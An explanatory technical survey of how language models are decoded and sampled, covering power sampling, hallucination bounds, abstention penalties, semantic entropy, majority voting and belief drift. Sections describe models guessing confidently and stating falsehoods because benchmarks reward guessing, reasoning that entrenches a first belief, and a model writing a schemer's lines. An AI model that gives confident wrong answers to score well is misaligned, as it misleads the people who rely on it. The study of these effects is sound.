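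No polynomial-time decoder that can only query next-token probabilities can be optimal for every distribution. Suppose that every option is equally likely after each prefix the decoder has checked. Any unchecked branch might still contain a better text, so the decoder has to check nearly all of them. With two tokens and 100 positions, there are more than 10³⁰ complete texts.

Temperatures between 0 and 1 suit a compromise between variety and likelihood. Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, in *Temperature Sampling is Entropy-Optimal*, look for the sampling rule with the highest total entropy among those that keep the average log probability of the drawn tokens above a set level. Writing p for the model's probability and λ for the weight on likelihood, the problem at each step is to choose the sampling probabilities q that maximise

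−Σ q(v) ln q(v) + λ Σ q(v) ln p(v).

The solution is to make q(v) proportional to p(v)^λ, which is temperature sampling with T = 1/λ. The same temperature applies at every step.

This derivation assumes that earlier draws don't affect the next-token distributions, but in a real model each draw changes the forecasts that follow. Applying the same calculation to complete texts gives a different answer, which is to raise each text's probability to the power λ.

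### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

The two-letter source shows the difference between these adjustments. At T = 0.5, the program squares the probabilities at each position and rescales them, so the first letter is "b" with probability 0.55² / (0.45² + 0.55²) = 0.60. If it instead squares the probabilities of the three complete texts and rescales once, the first letter is "a" with probability 0.57.

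| Text | Original probability | Squared token by token | Squared as whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.450 | 0.401 | 0.572 |
| ba | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.214 |
| bb | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.214 |

Lowering the temperature has reduced the most probable text's share of draws from 45% to 40%. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, trace the difference between token-level and sequence-level sharpening to the order of two operations. Token-level sharpening adds up the probabilities of all the texts that start with "b" and then squares the total, which gives 0.55² = 0.303. Sequence-level sharpening squares each text's probability first and then adds, which gives 0.275² + 0.275² = 0.151. For "a" the order doesn't matter, because only one text starts with it. Token-level sharpening therefore favours a first token that leads to many texts of middling probability over one that leads to a single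 highly probable text.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) points out that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token texts. Suppose that "a" comes first with probability 0.1 and has only one continuation, while "b" comes first with probability 0.9 and has a million equally likely ones. Squaring the probabilities token by token gives "b" a probability of 0.988, whereas squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives "a" a probability of 0.9999.

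Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the exact correction. With a power of α, sequence-level sharpening gives the next token v a probability proportional to

p(v)^α × Σ p(future | v)^α,

where the sum runs over every way the text could continue after v. The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling at T = 1/α. The second is large when v leads to a few likely continuations and small when it leads to many unlikely ones. In the two-letter example it is 1 for "a" and 0.5 for "b". At the last token there is no future left, and the two methods agree.

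To illustrate why this could matter for reasoning, they describe a model that can either guess the answer to a sum or plan a calculation first. It guesses with probability 0.6 and plans with probability 0.4. Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55% of the time, so the model is right 71% of the time overall. With α = 4, token-level sharpening reduces the chance of planning to 0.165, and accuracy rises only to 74%. Sequence-level sharpening raises the chance of planning to 0.55 and accuracy to 86%. The improvement depends on the example's numbers, which make the most likely complete text a correct one.

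### Drawing from sharpened texts

Sampling exactly from the sharpened distribution would require summing p(text)^α over all possible texts, and there are far too many to compute. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities. The program first writes a block of text at a low temperature. It then picks a random position, regenerates everything after it, and either keeps or rejects the new version. The choice depends on each version's probability under the model, raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the procedure was to propose each one.

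In the two-letter example with a power of 2, suppose the program proposes complete texts by plain sampling. It always accepts a change from "ba" to "ab" but accepts the reverse with probability 0.275/0.45 = 0.61. After enough steps, the current text is "ab" 57% of the time, as in the table. For long texts, reaching the target distribution can take an impractical number of steps. Karan and Du used α = 4 and ten revision attempts for each block of 192 tokens, so their draws only approximate the sharpened distribution. They estimate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

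They tested it mainly on base models, without further training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, with plain sampling and 74.8% with their method. Reinforcement learning on similar problems brought the same model to 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the method reached 57.3% and the trained model 53.7%. The sharpened model's answers also varied more than the trained model's, so further attempts at a problem were more likely to succeed where the first had failed.

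With ordinary sampling at T = 0.25, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 69.0% of MATH500, so lowering the temperature accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. Zhou and colleagues later retested the method, averaging the results over eight runs. The table shows how many percentage points the method added to the low-temperature score in each study. GPQA is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

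| Model | Test | Karan and Du | Rerun by Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 3.6 | −0.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 14.7 | 2.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 7.1 | −0.7 |

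The average advantage fell from 6.6 points to 2.4. It disappeared on GPQA and held up best in mathematics. Some settings differed, including a higher power on HumanEval and longer answers on GPQA.

Zhou and colleagues think that the original method wastes many of its revisions. A solution contains a few decisions, such as which proof strategy to use, and many tokens that only carry them out, so a randomly chosen position usually falls among the latter. Their version restarts more often where the entropy of the forecast has just jumped. To check that such positions mark decisions, they regenerated solutions from points with large and small jumps. The share of distinct final answers was 0.63 after large jumps and 0.47 after small ones. With their version, the advantage over low-temperature sampling on MATH500 rose to 9.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On GPQA, the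 advantage was at most one point for the three models in the table.

Other follow-ups mainly reduce the computation needed. Ji and colleagues estimate the correction factor for future text directly, from eight trial continuations of each of the eight most probable candidates. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, their method cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes, at 75.8% accuracy.

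*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates several texts in parallel at T = 1/α and gives each one a weight. Low-temperature sampling divides by Σ p(v)^α at every step to make the probabilities add up to 1, and the method undoes this division by multiplying the weight by the same sum. In the two-letter example, the sum at the second position is 1 after "a" and 0.5 after "b". Multiplying the token-level probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 by these sums, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, restores the sequence-level probability of 0.57 for "a". The program periodically copies high-weight texts and discards low-weight ones. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC took 1.61 times as long as plain sampling and reached 71.5% accuracy, while Metropolis-Hastings took 28.3 times as long and reached 70.6%.

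Scores from different papers are hard to compare. With plain sampling, Qwen2.5-7B solves about 33% of HumanEval in Karan and Du and in Zhou et al., but 64% in Azizi et al. That difference is larger than any gain in the table.

### When likelier texts are wrong

Sharpening whole texts helps only if the correct ones tend to be more probable under the model. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, make this precise. Let P be the chance that a text drawn with power α is correct, and let δ be the average log probability of the correct texts minus that of the incorrect ones, with both averages taken over the sharpened distribution. Then

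dP/dα = P(1 − P) δ.

A little more sharpening raises accuracy if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative. As α grows without limit, accuracy comes to depend only on whether the most probable text is correct. In the two-letter example, if "ba" were the right answer, squaring the probabilities of whole texts would lower the chance of drawing it from 0.275 to 0.214.

The best power also varies from problem to problem. Xiao and colleagues tried five values of α on 20 MATH500 problems. Average accuracy was 17 percentage points lower with the usual α of 4 for every problem than with the best value for each, and 13 points lower with α = 2. Their method adjusts α for each problem, using agreement among sampled answers as a substitute for knowing which are correct. It reached 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it takes a majority vote over many samples, so this figure isn't comparable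 with the accuracy of a single draw.

A model trained with reinforcement learning may gain little from sharpening, or even lose accuracy. Ji and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.25 reduced the MATH500 score of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL from 49.2% to 41.2%. They suggest that the training had already sharpened the model's distribution, which would explain why the score didn't rise better than it explains why it fell by eight points. When they approximated sharpening over whole sequences, using the corresponding power of 4, the score was 50.2%, slightly above the original. This suggests that the damage came from sharpening one token at a time.

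## How one sampled answer hides the uncertainty behind it

Sampling one answer discards the probabilities of all the others, even at a temperature of 1. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

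Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. This forecast accurately represents the model's uncertainty, and a program that samples from it without adjustment draws each date with the probability the model gave it. But the output contains only one date, such as "3 July", and that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365 on average. A reader can't tell from the output whether the model gave 3 July a probability of 1/365 or 0.99.

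### Generating valid text is harder than recognising it

A model can repeat mistakes in its training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model would make errors even if that text had none. Their proof compares generating text with the easier task of telling valid text from errors.

Call the set of plausible valid texts V and the set of plausible errors E, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. In the easier task, half of the examples come from the training text and half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as a test for validity: accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. Let m be the share of examples on which this test is mistaken. The probability that the model generates an error is then at least

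2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, as with dates. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's own output to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E| and the share of real text to which it does the same. Minimising log loss tends to close this gap, for the reason given in the rescaling argument for calibration.

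The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mix of examples. An error that the test accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the examples, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the test rejects valid texts that make up a share s of the training text, they make up s/2 of the examples, and the model must put a total probability of at least s − δ on texts at or below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors account for at least s − δ − |V|/|E|.

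Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and only the correct date is a valid response. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. An even forecast gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the test rejects every date, including the correct one, and misclassifies half of the examples. Because no date exceeds the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

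### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can calculate m for ordinary text, but it has a lower bound for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so training provides no information about a date that is missing from the text. The proof treats the missing dates as if they were picked at random after training, so no test can do better than chance on them.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many questions concern missing dates using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthday never appears there. The model will get nearly all of those birthdays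 wrong, so it should err on at least 20% of birthday questions.

These errors concern people who are missing from the text. The model could memorise the birthdays that appear once. The rate also counts statements, not people. If ten statements cover four people, two of them four times each and two of them once, half of the people appear once, but the rate is 20% because they account for two of the ten statements.

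Write sr for this rate, N for the number of training statements and |E| for the number of wrong answers per question. With probability at least 99%, the error rate is at least

sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The 2 counts the valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know". If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the lower limit on the error rate is 18.0% for 100 million statements but only 7.7% for one million, so 20% is an approximation for large datasets. It is also close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such datasets, because one that memorised every stated birthday and guessed evenly about the others would have an error rate of at most about sr + 13/√N.

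The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training, and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of each other. Relaxing this assumption would lower error rates, because a model can learn a pattern and apply it to cases it has not seen.

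The result is only a lower limit on the error rate. Country capitals appear many times in training text, so the limit for them is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But published books and articles also tend to appear many times, and models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that networks may be poor at storing such facts.

### Why a base model rarely answers "I don't know"

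A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. The theorem allows this only when δ is large. If the training text always states the date, such a model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in real text, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero.

The model would also have a very high log loss. It is forecasting what the writer put next, and people who write about a birthday usually know the date, even if the model has no information about it. An obituary that omits the date seldom mentions the omission. Suppose the text answers 95% of birthday questions with a date and the other 5% with "I don't know". The best forecast for a stranger's birthday then gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.05 and spreads the remaining 0.95 over the dates. Sampling from it produces a wrong date 94.7% of the time, but raising "I don't know" to 0.5 would add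 0.49 nats to the expected loss on each question.

This argument applies to base models. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, and post-training can move a model towards that behaviour. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

### When a guess pays

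Many tests discourage abstention. Under right-or-wrong marking, an answer with probability p of being correct scores p on average and an abstention scores zero, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave little.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made many more errors. If a correct answer earned one point, an error lost one and an abstention scored zero,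 o4-mini would average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

p > L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) For the first letter of the two-writer text, where the better guess has probability 0.58, answering raises the expected score as long as the penalty is below 1.38. For the unknown birthday, answering raises the expected score only if the penalty is below 1/364 of a point.

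Awarding t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive when t = L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a rule in the prompts of existing benchmarks, so that a model can guess on one question and abstain on another.

### How models respond to a stated penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated thresholds. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored worse than a model that never answered.

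The threshold had little effect on how often smaller open models abstained. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model bases its abstentions on how likely it is to be right.

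Part of the difficulty is applying the rule, even when the probability is available. Moon gave the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the models averaged 0.037.

Training on the penalty has had mixed results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility: Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) could not establish a consistent gain from reinforcement learning with Qwen3-14B. It describes a possible obstacle in the training method, which compares each sampled response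 with the others in its group. If every response in the group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all of their rewards by the same amount, so the comparison cancels the change.

Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which answers to release, using questions paired with the model's own answers and labels for their correctness. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this worked better than asking the original model whether its answer was true and recalibrating the resulting probability. The component answered 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The other method answered 20.2%, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. On another dataset, NQ-Open, 43.0% of the answers the component released were wrong, and abstaining every time would have scored better.

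A model may have the information it needs to abstain before it produces the first word of its answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models by comparing the highest logit among tokens that begin a reply such as "I don't know" with the highest among all other tokens. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But the logits still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier using the activity of selected parts of the network chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the logits did.

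### Sampling again and comparing meanings

Sampling a second answer can reveal some of the uncertainty that the first one hid. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether the two answers agreed. The program kept the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The table compares average SimpleQA scores with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no stated penalty | Same, with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with check |
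|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check needs three model calls instead of one, and it discards some correct answers, which lowers plain accuracy. Two independent draws both produce answer v with probability p(v)², so the answers the program returns follow the squared and rescaled distribution. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the power of 2 and rescaling them gives the same distribution, but here the program returns no answer when the draws disagree. For an unknown birthday, with 365 equally likely dates, the draws agree on average once in 365 times.

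More draws allow a finer measure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to detect what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary and incorrect answers. The program samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other, according to a model trained to judge entailment. It then computes the entropy of the group shares,

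H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If all ten answers say "Paris" in different words, the semantic entropy is zero. A split of seven to three gives 0.61 nats. Ten draws from the even birthday forecast give ten different dates 88% of the time, and the entropy is then ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The forecast's true entropy is 5.90, but k samples can never show more than ln k. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by ln k to make results from different sample sizes comparable.

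The method requires no retraining, and according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* it consistently detected errors better than measures based on token probabilities. But it multiplies the computation needed to generate answers and adds the entailment checks. The program compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group (*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, 2026), so 25 answers that all disagree require 300 comparisons, each in both directions.

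Long answers contain many claims, so grouping whole answers is of little use. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) instead takes one claim at a time and sorts 25 fresh responses to the same prompt by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

Semantic entropy depends only on the model's distribution over answers, so it misses errors the model makes consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUC for telling them apart was only 0.58. Classifiers using the model's internal activity reached 0.77 to 0.92. The test used five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 with nucleus sampling, which may have hidden some of the disagreement in the forecast.

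The measure can also be high when nothing is wrong. A model asked to name a French city may give a different correct answer each time. As with any estimate of total uncertainty, disagreement among the samples does not show whether the model lacks information or the question has several good answers.

### Voting over reasoning paths

When a model reasons before it answers, its answers also form a mixture. The probability of an answer is

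P(answer) = Σ P(path) P(answer | path),

where the sum runs over all the chains of reasoning that the model might write. Summing over them directly is impossible, but a program can sample several complete solutions and count the final answers. Wang and colleagues proposed taking the most common one in 2022, under the name self-consistency.

Suppose one line of reasoning has probability 0.4 and leads to the answer 12, while two others have probability 0.3 each and lead to 15. A program that follows the most probable path answers 12, although 15 has a total probability of 0.6. The answer is 15 in 60% of single random draws, 75% of majority votes over 11 draws, and about 98% of majority votes over 101 draws.

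Whether voting helps depends on which answer is correct. If the correct answer is 12, voting lowers the chance of getting it from 40% with one draw to 25% with 11 and 2% with 101. Voting favors the model's most probable answer, so it filters out mistakes that vary from draw to draw but makes an error more likely when the most probable answer is wrong. It also needs final answers that a program can match, which is easier for numbers than for essays.

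Voting over several sampled answers also returns a single answer. If a model guesses an unknown birthday ten times, the winning date is as likely to be wrong as a single guess. The uncertainty is visible only if the program also reports the winner's share of the vote. That share estimates the chance that another sampled solution would reach the same answer. This can be well below the chance that the answer is correct, as the base models' mathematics results showed.

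With few samples, an answer's share of them is a rough estimate of its probability. If the true probability is 0.6, the typical error is about 15 percentage points with ten samples and 7 with fifty. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and the model has to generate a complete solution for each one.

### Asking for a confidence

A model can also state the probability that its answer is correct. This takes a few extra tokens or, in the format used by *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a second prompt, which the model answers with a whole number from 0 to 100. The model has no incentive to report this probability honestly unless training scores it with a suitable rule. Damani and colleagues did this by subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer.

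Their reward is closely related to the penalties for guessing. Put the abstention score on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, so that answering pays when the probability of being correct exceeds t. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states a confidence q is in effect agreeing to answer at every threshold below q and to abstain at every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

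∫₀^q (c − t) dt = cq − q²/2 = ½[c − (q − c)²],

which is exactly half of the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Understating q forgoes thresholds at which answering would have paid, and overstating it accepts some at which it would not.

With an honest q, a user or a program can apply any threshold afterwards, without relying on the model to follow one. Moon tried this with a different signal, the model's recalibrated probability that its own answer is true. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the program released answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were correct. The recalibration did not always carry over to new questions. After calibration on TriviaQA, the program did worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects.

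Training a model to state how likely its answer is to be correct can fail. Moon trained three copies of a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to state the recalibrated probability, and two of them gave 29% for nearly every answer. Their Brier scores improved because the original model had given probabilities near 100%, but giving nearly every answer the same probability was useless for choosing which answers to trust. The same procedure worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values.

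Even a perfectly accurate confidence score describes only the sampled answer. If a model states 30%, readers cannot tell whether the remaining 70% belongs to one other answer or is spread over hundreds. A false answer also stays in the text, whatever confidence accompanies it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be wrong every time, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error, while people who ignored the number would still read a false statement.

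## Generating text from one's own samples

At a temperature of 1, adding each drawn token to the context makes the finished text follow the model's distribution, so the practice is not in itself an error.

### An exact draw from the distribution over texts

The probability that the loop generates a particular text is the product of the probabilities of its draws. By the chain rule, this product equals the probability the model assigns to the whole text.

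In the two-writer example, the loop generates "aa" with probability 0.58 × 0.845 = 0.49. Picking one writer at random and using that writer for both letters gives the same probability, 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49. The table compares this with a program that doesn't add its draws to the context, so it uses the first forecast for both letters.

| Text | Draws added to the context | Draws left out |
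|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.49 | 0.336 |
| ab | 0.09 | 0.244 |
| ba | 0.09 | 0.244 |
| bb | 0.33 | 0.176 |

The second program gets each letter right on average, but it mixes the two writers within a text. Nearly half of its texts contain both letters, compared with 18% of real ones.

The first draws therefore act as a choice of writer, although no part of the program picks one. After two letters, 82% of the generated texts are either "aa" or "bb", and in those texts the model's weight on one of the writers is above 0.98. Later forecasts follow that writer's habits. Over many long runs, 60% settle on A and contain about 90% "a"s, and the other 40% settle on B.

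### The martingale property

After one sampled letter, the weight on A is 0.931 if the letter is "a" and 0.143 if it is "b". Weighted by how often the program draws each letter, the average is

0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.143 = 0.60,

the same as before the draw. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. For any hypothesis h, text x and next token v,

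Σ P(v | x) P(h | x, v) = Σ P(h | x) P(v | h, x) = P(h | x),

where the sums run over v. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the forecasts of h add up to 1. The average is still 0.60 after two letters, or after a thousand.

The weight on a writer does change within individual runs. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges in the long run. This weight can settle only near 0 or near 1, so it must approach 1 in 60% of runs to keep the average at 0.60. In every run, nearly all the weight eventually goes to one writer, but the starting forecast can't be used to predict which way the weights will move.

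### What an adjusted draw does to the weights

A temperature other than 1 breaks this balance. The program draws each token from the adjusted probabilities, but the network has no input for the temperature, so it computes its next forecast as if the context had come from the unadjusted ones.

Write p(v) for the forecast and q(v) for the probability with which the program actually draws v. The expected weight on h after the draw is

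P(h | x) × Σ P(v | h, x) q(v)/p(v).

If q equals p, the sum is 1 and the weight stays the same on average. At T = 0.5, the program draws "a" 1.13 times as often as the forecast implies and "b" 0.82 times as often. Writer A produces "a" 90% of the time, so the sum for A is 0.9 × 1.13 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 1.10, and the average weight rises from 0.60 to 0.66. The table shows the effects of other settings, including greedy decoding.

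| Decoding | Chance that the first letter is "a" | Average weight on A after one letter | Runs that settle on A | Share of "a" in the long run in those texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 56% | 75% |
| T = 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 60% | 90% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 66% | 99% |
| Greedy | 1 | 0.93 | 100% | 100% |

Under greedy decoding, the weight on A rises to 0.992 after two letters, though nothing has been observed. The program was always going to write "aa", so someone who knew the decoding rule would learn nothing from seeing it. The network's forecasts are right for a text in which a writer wrote "aa".

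The last column shows a second distortion. A text written at T = 0.5 settles on A but contains far fewer "b"s than A would use. Top-k and nucleus sampling also upset the balance, because they too draw from a distribution other than the forecast. Facts fixed outside the text raise a separate problem, even at T = 1.

### Testing whether a model's forecasts drift

In 2024, Falck and colleagues tested whether a model's forecasts have the martingale property. One of their examples is a clinical trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the generated results change the forecast for the next patient on average, the model's own output has changed its prediction. They call this an introspective hallucination.

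In their coin test, Falck and colleagues gave each model 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, then had it continue the sequence many times. One statistic measured whether the average flip changed along the continuation. The other measured whether a sampled flip was as strongly related to much later flips as to the next one. They compared both statistics with the range in which a Bayesian forecaster's values would fall 95% of the time.

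Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models left it. The models did worse on numbers drawn from a bell curve. In the case reported in most detail, all except GPT-3.5 were clearly outside the range. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

Long continuations are a severe test because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian updating at each step would do so at least once in 63% of 100-step continuations. The largest GPT-3 model did better on the coins than its successors, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain this.

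In a later test with ordinary questions, described in *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, one letter per line. They could read each option's probability directly from the logits instead of estimating it from samples. In their main example, Llama's average forecast drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that a handful of earlier answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty, which steadies later forecasts.

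Starting the list with answers that the model had given independently to the plain question reduced the drift. Fine-tuning the model to make its early forecasts match its average forecasts a few answers later also reduced it.

Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt their description of the settled forecast as the model's true belief. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once and 50% when they used its settled answers without a starting list. The instruction to answer repeatedly seems to have changed the forecast. With five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78%, but the expected calibration error was 0.197, compared with 0.107 for the plain question. Adding the fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.067. Kim and colleagues conclude that steady forecasts need not be well calibrated.

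### Reasoning that entrenches a first view

A model that reasons before answering also conditions on its own draws, and these may be arguments. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether such reasoning moves a model's opinion in a predictable direction. They recorded the belief expressed at the start of the reasoning and the change that followed, then fitted the line

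change in belief = M × first belief + constant.

M should be zero for a Bayesian reasoner, because the first belief does not predict the change. A positive M means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He et al. call belief entrenchment.

He et al. tested six models on questions about future events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions to accept or reject research papers. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for future events, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. At 0.103, the gap between a belief that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.2 widens by about 0.06 with each step of reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, M was positive in all nine combinations, but the study did not examine such training systematically.

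Prompting for critical thinking lowered the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate between two copies of a model did better on future events, where no score differed significantly from zero, but several debates about papers scored above 0.15.

On the questions about future events, He and colleagues found worse Brier scores where M was further from zero. At an M of about 0.04, the fitted score was worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If a positive M only meant that a model starts cautiously and becomes more confident as it works out the answer, its forecasts should improve instead. He and colleagues found no such link between M and Brier scores for the papers.

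Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned the belief scores, so the scores contain errors. Random errors in the first score would push M down, because scoring the first belief too high makes the change that follows look too low. These errors are therefore unlikely to explain the positive results.

The decoding rule is a more serious complication. In the two-writer example at T = 0.5, a starting weight of 0.6 rises to 0.66 on average, and by symmetry a starting weight of 0.4 falls to 0.34. Between these two points, the slope of the average change against the starting weight is 0.6, even though the network's updating is exactly Bayesian. A positive M therefore shows a fault in the network's updating only if the program sampled the reasoning at a temperature of 1.

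### Reading the model as a simulator

A view based on how generated text develops spread among AI safety researchers from 2022. It describes the network as a simulator, meaning a fixed rule for continuing any text, much as the laws of physics are a rule for how any situation develops. The rule generates the writers and characters in the text, who can have beliefs and aims that the rule lacks. For instance, the two-writer network can continue one text as A and another as B, but it isn't trained to advance either writer's aims.

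Distinguishing a network from the characters it writes helps to avoid judging the network by one of them. A wrong answer may come from a character who would be expected to give it, and a different prompt may produce a character who would answer correctly. The distinction also explains why a base model can write a schemer's lines without having been trained to scheme.

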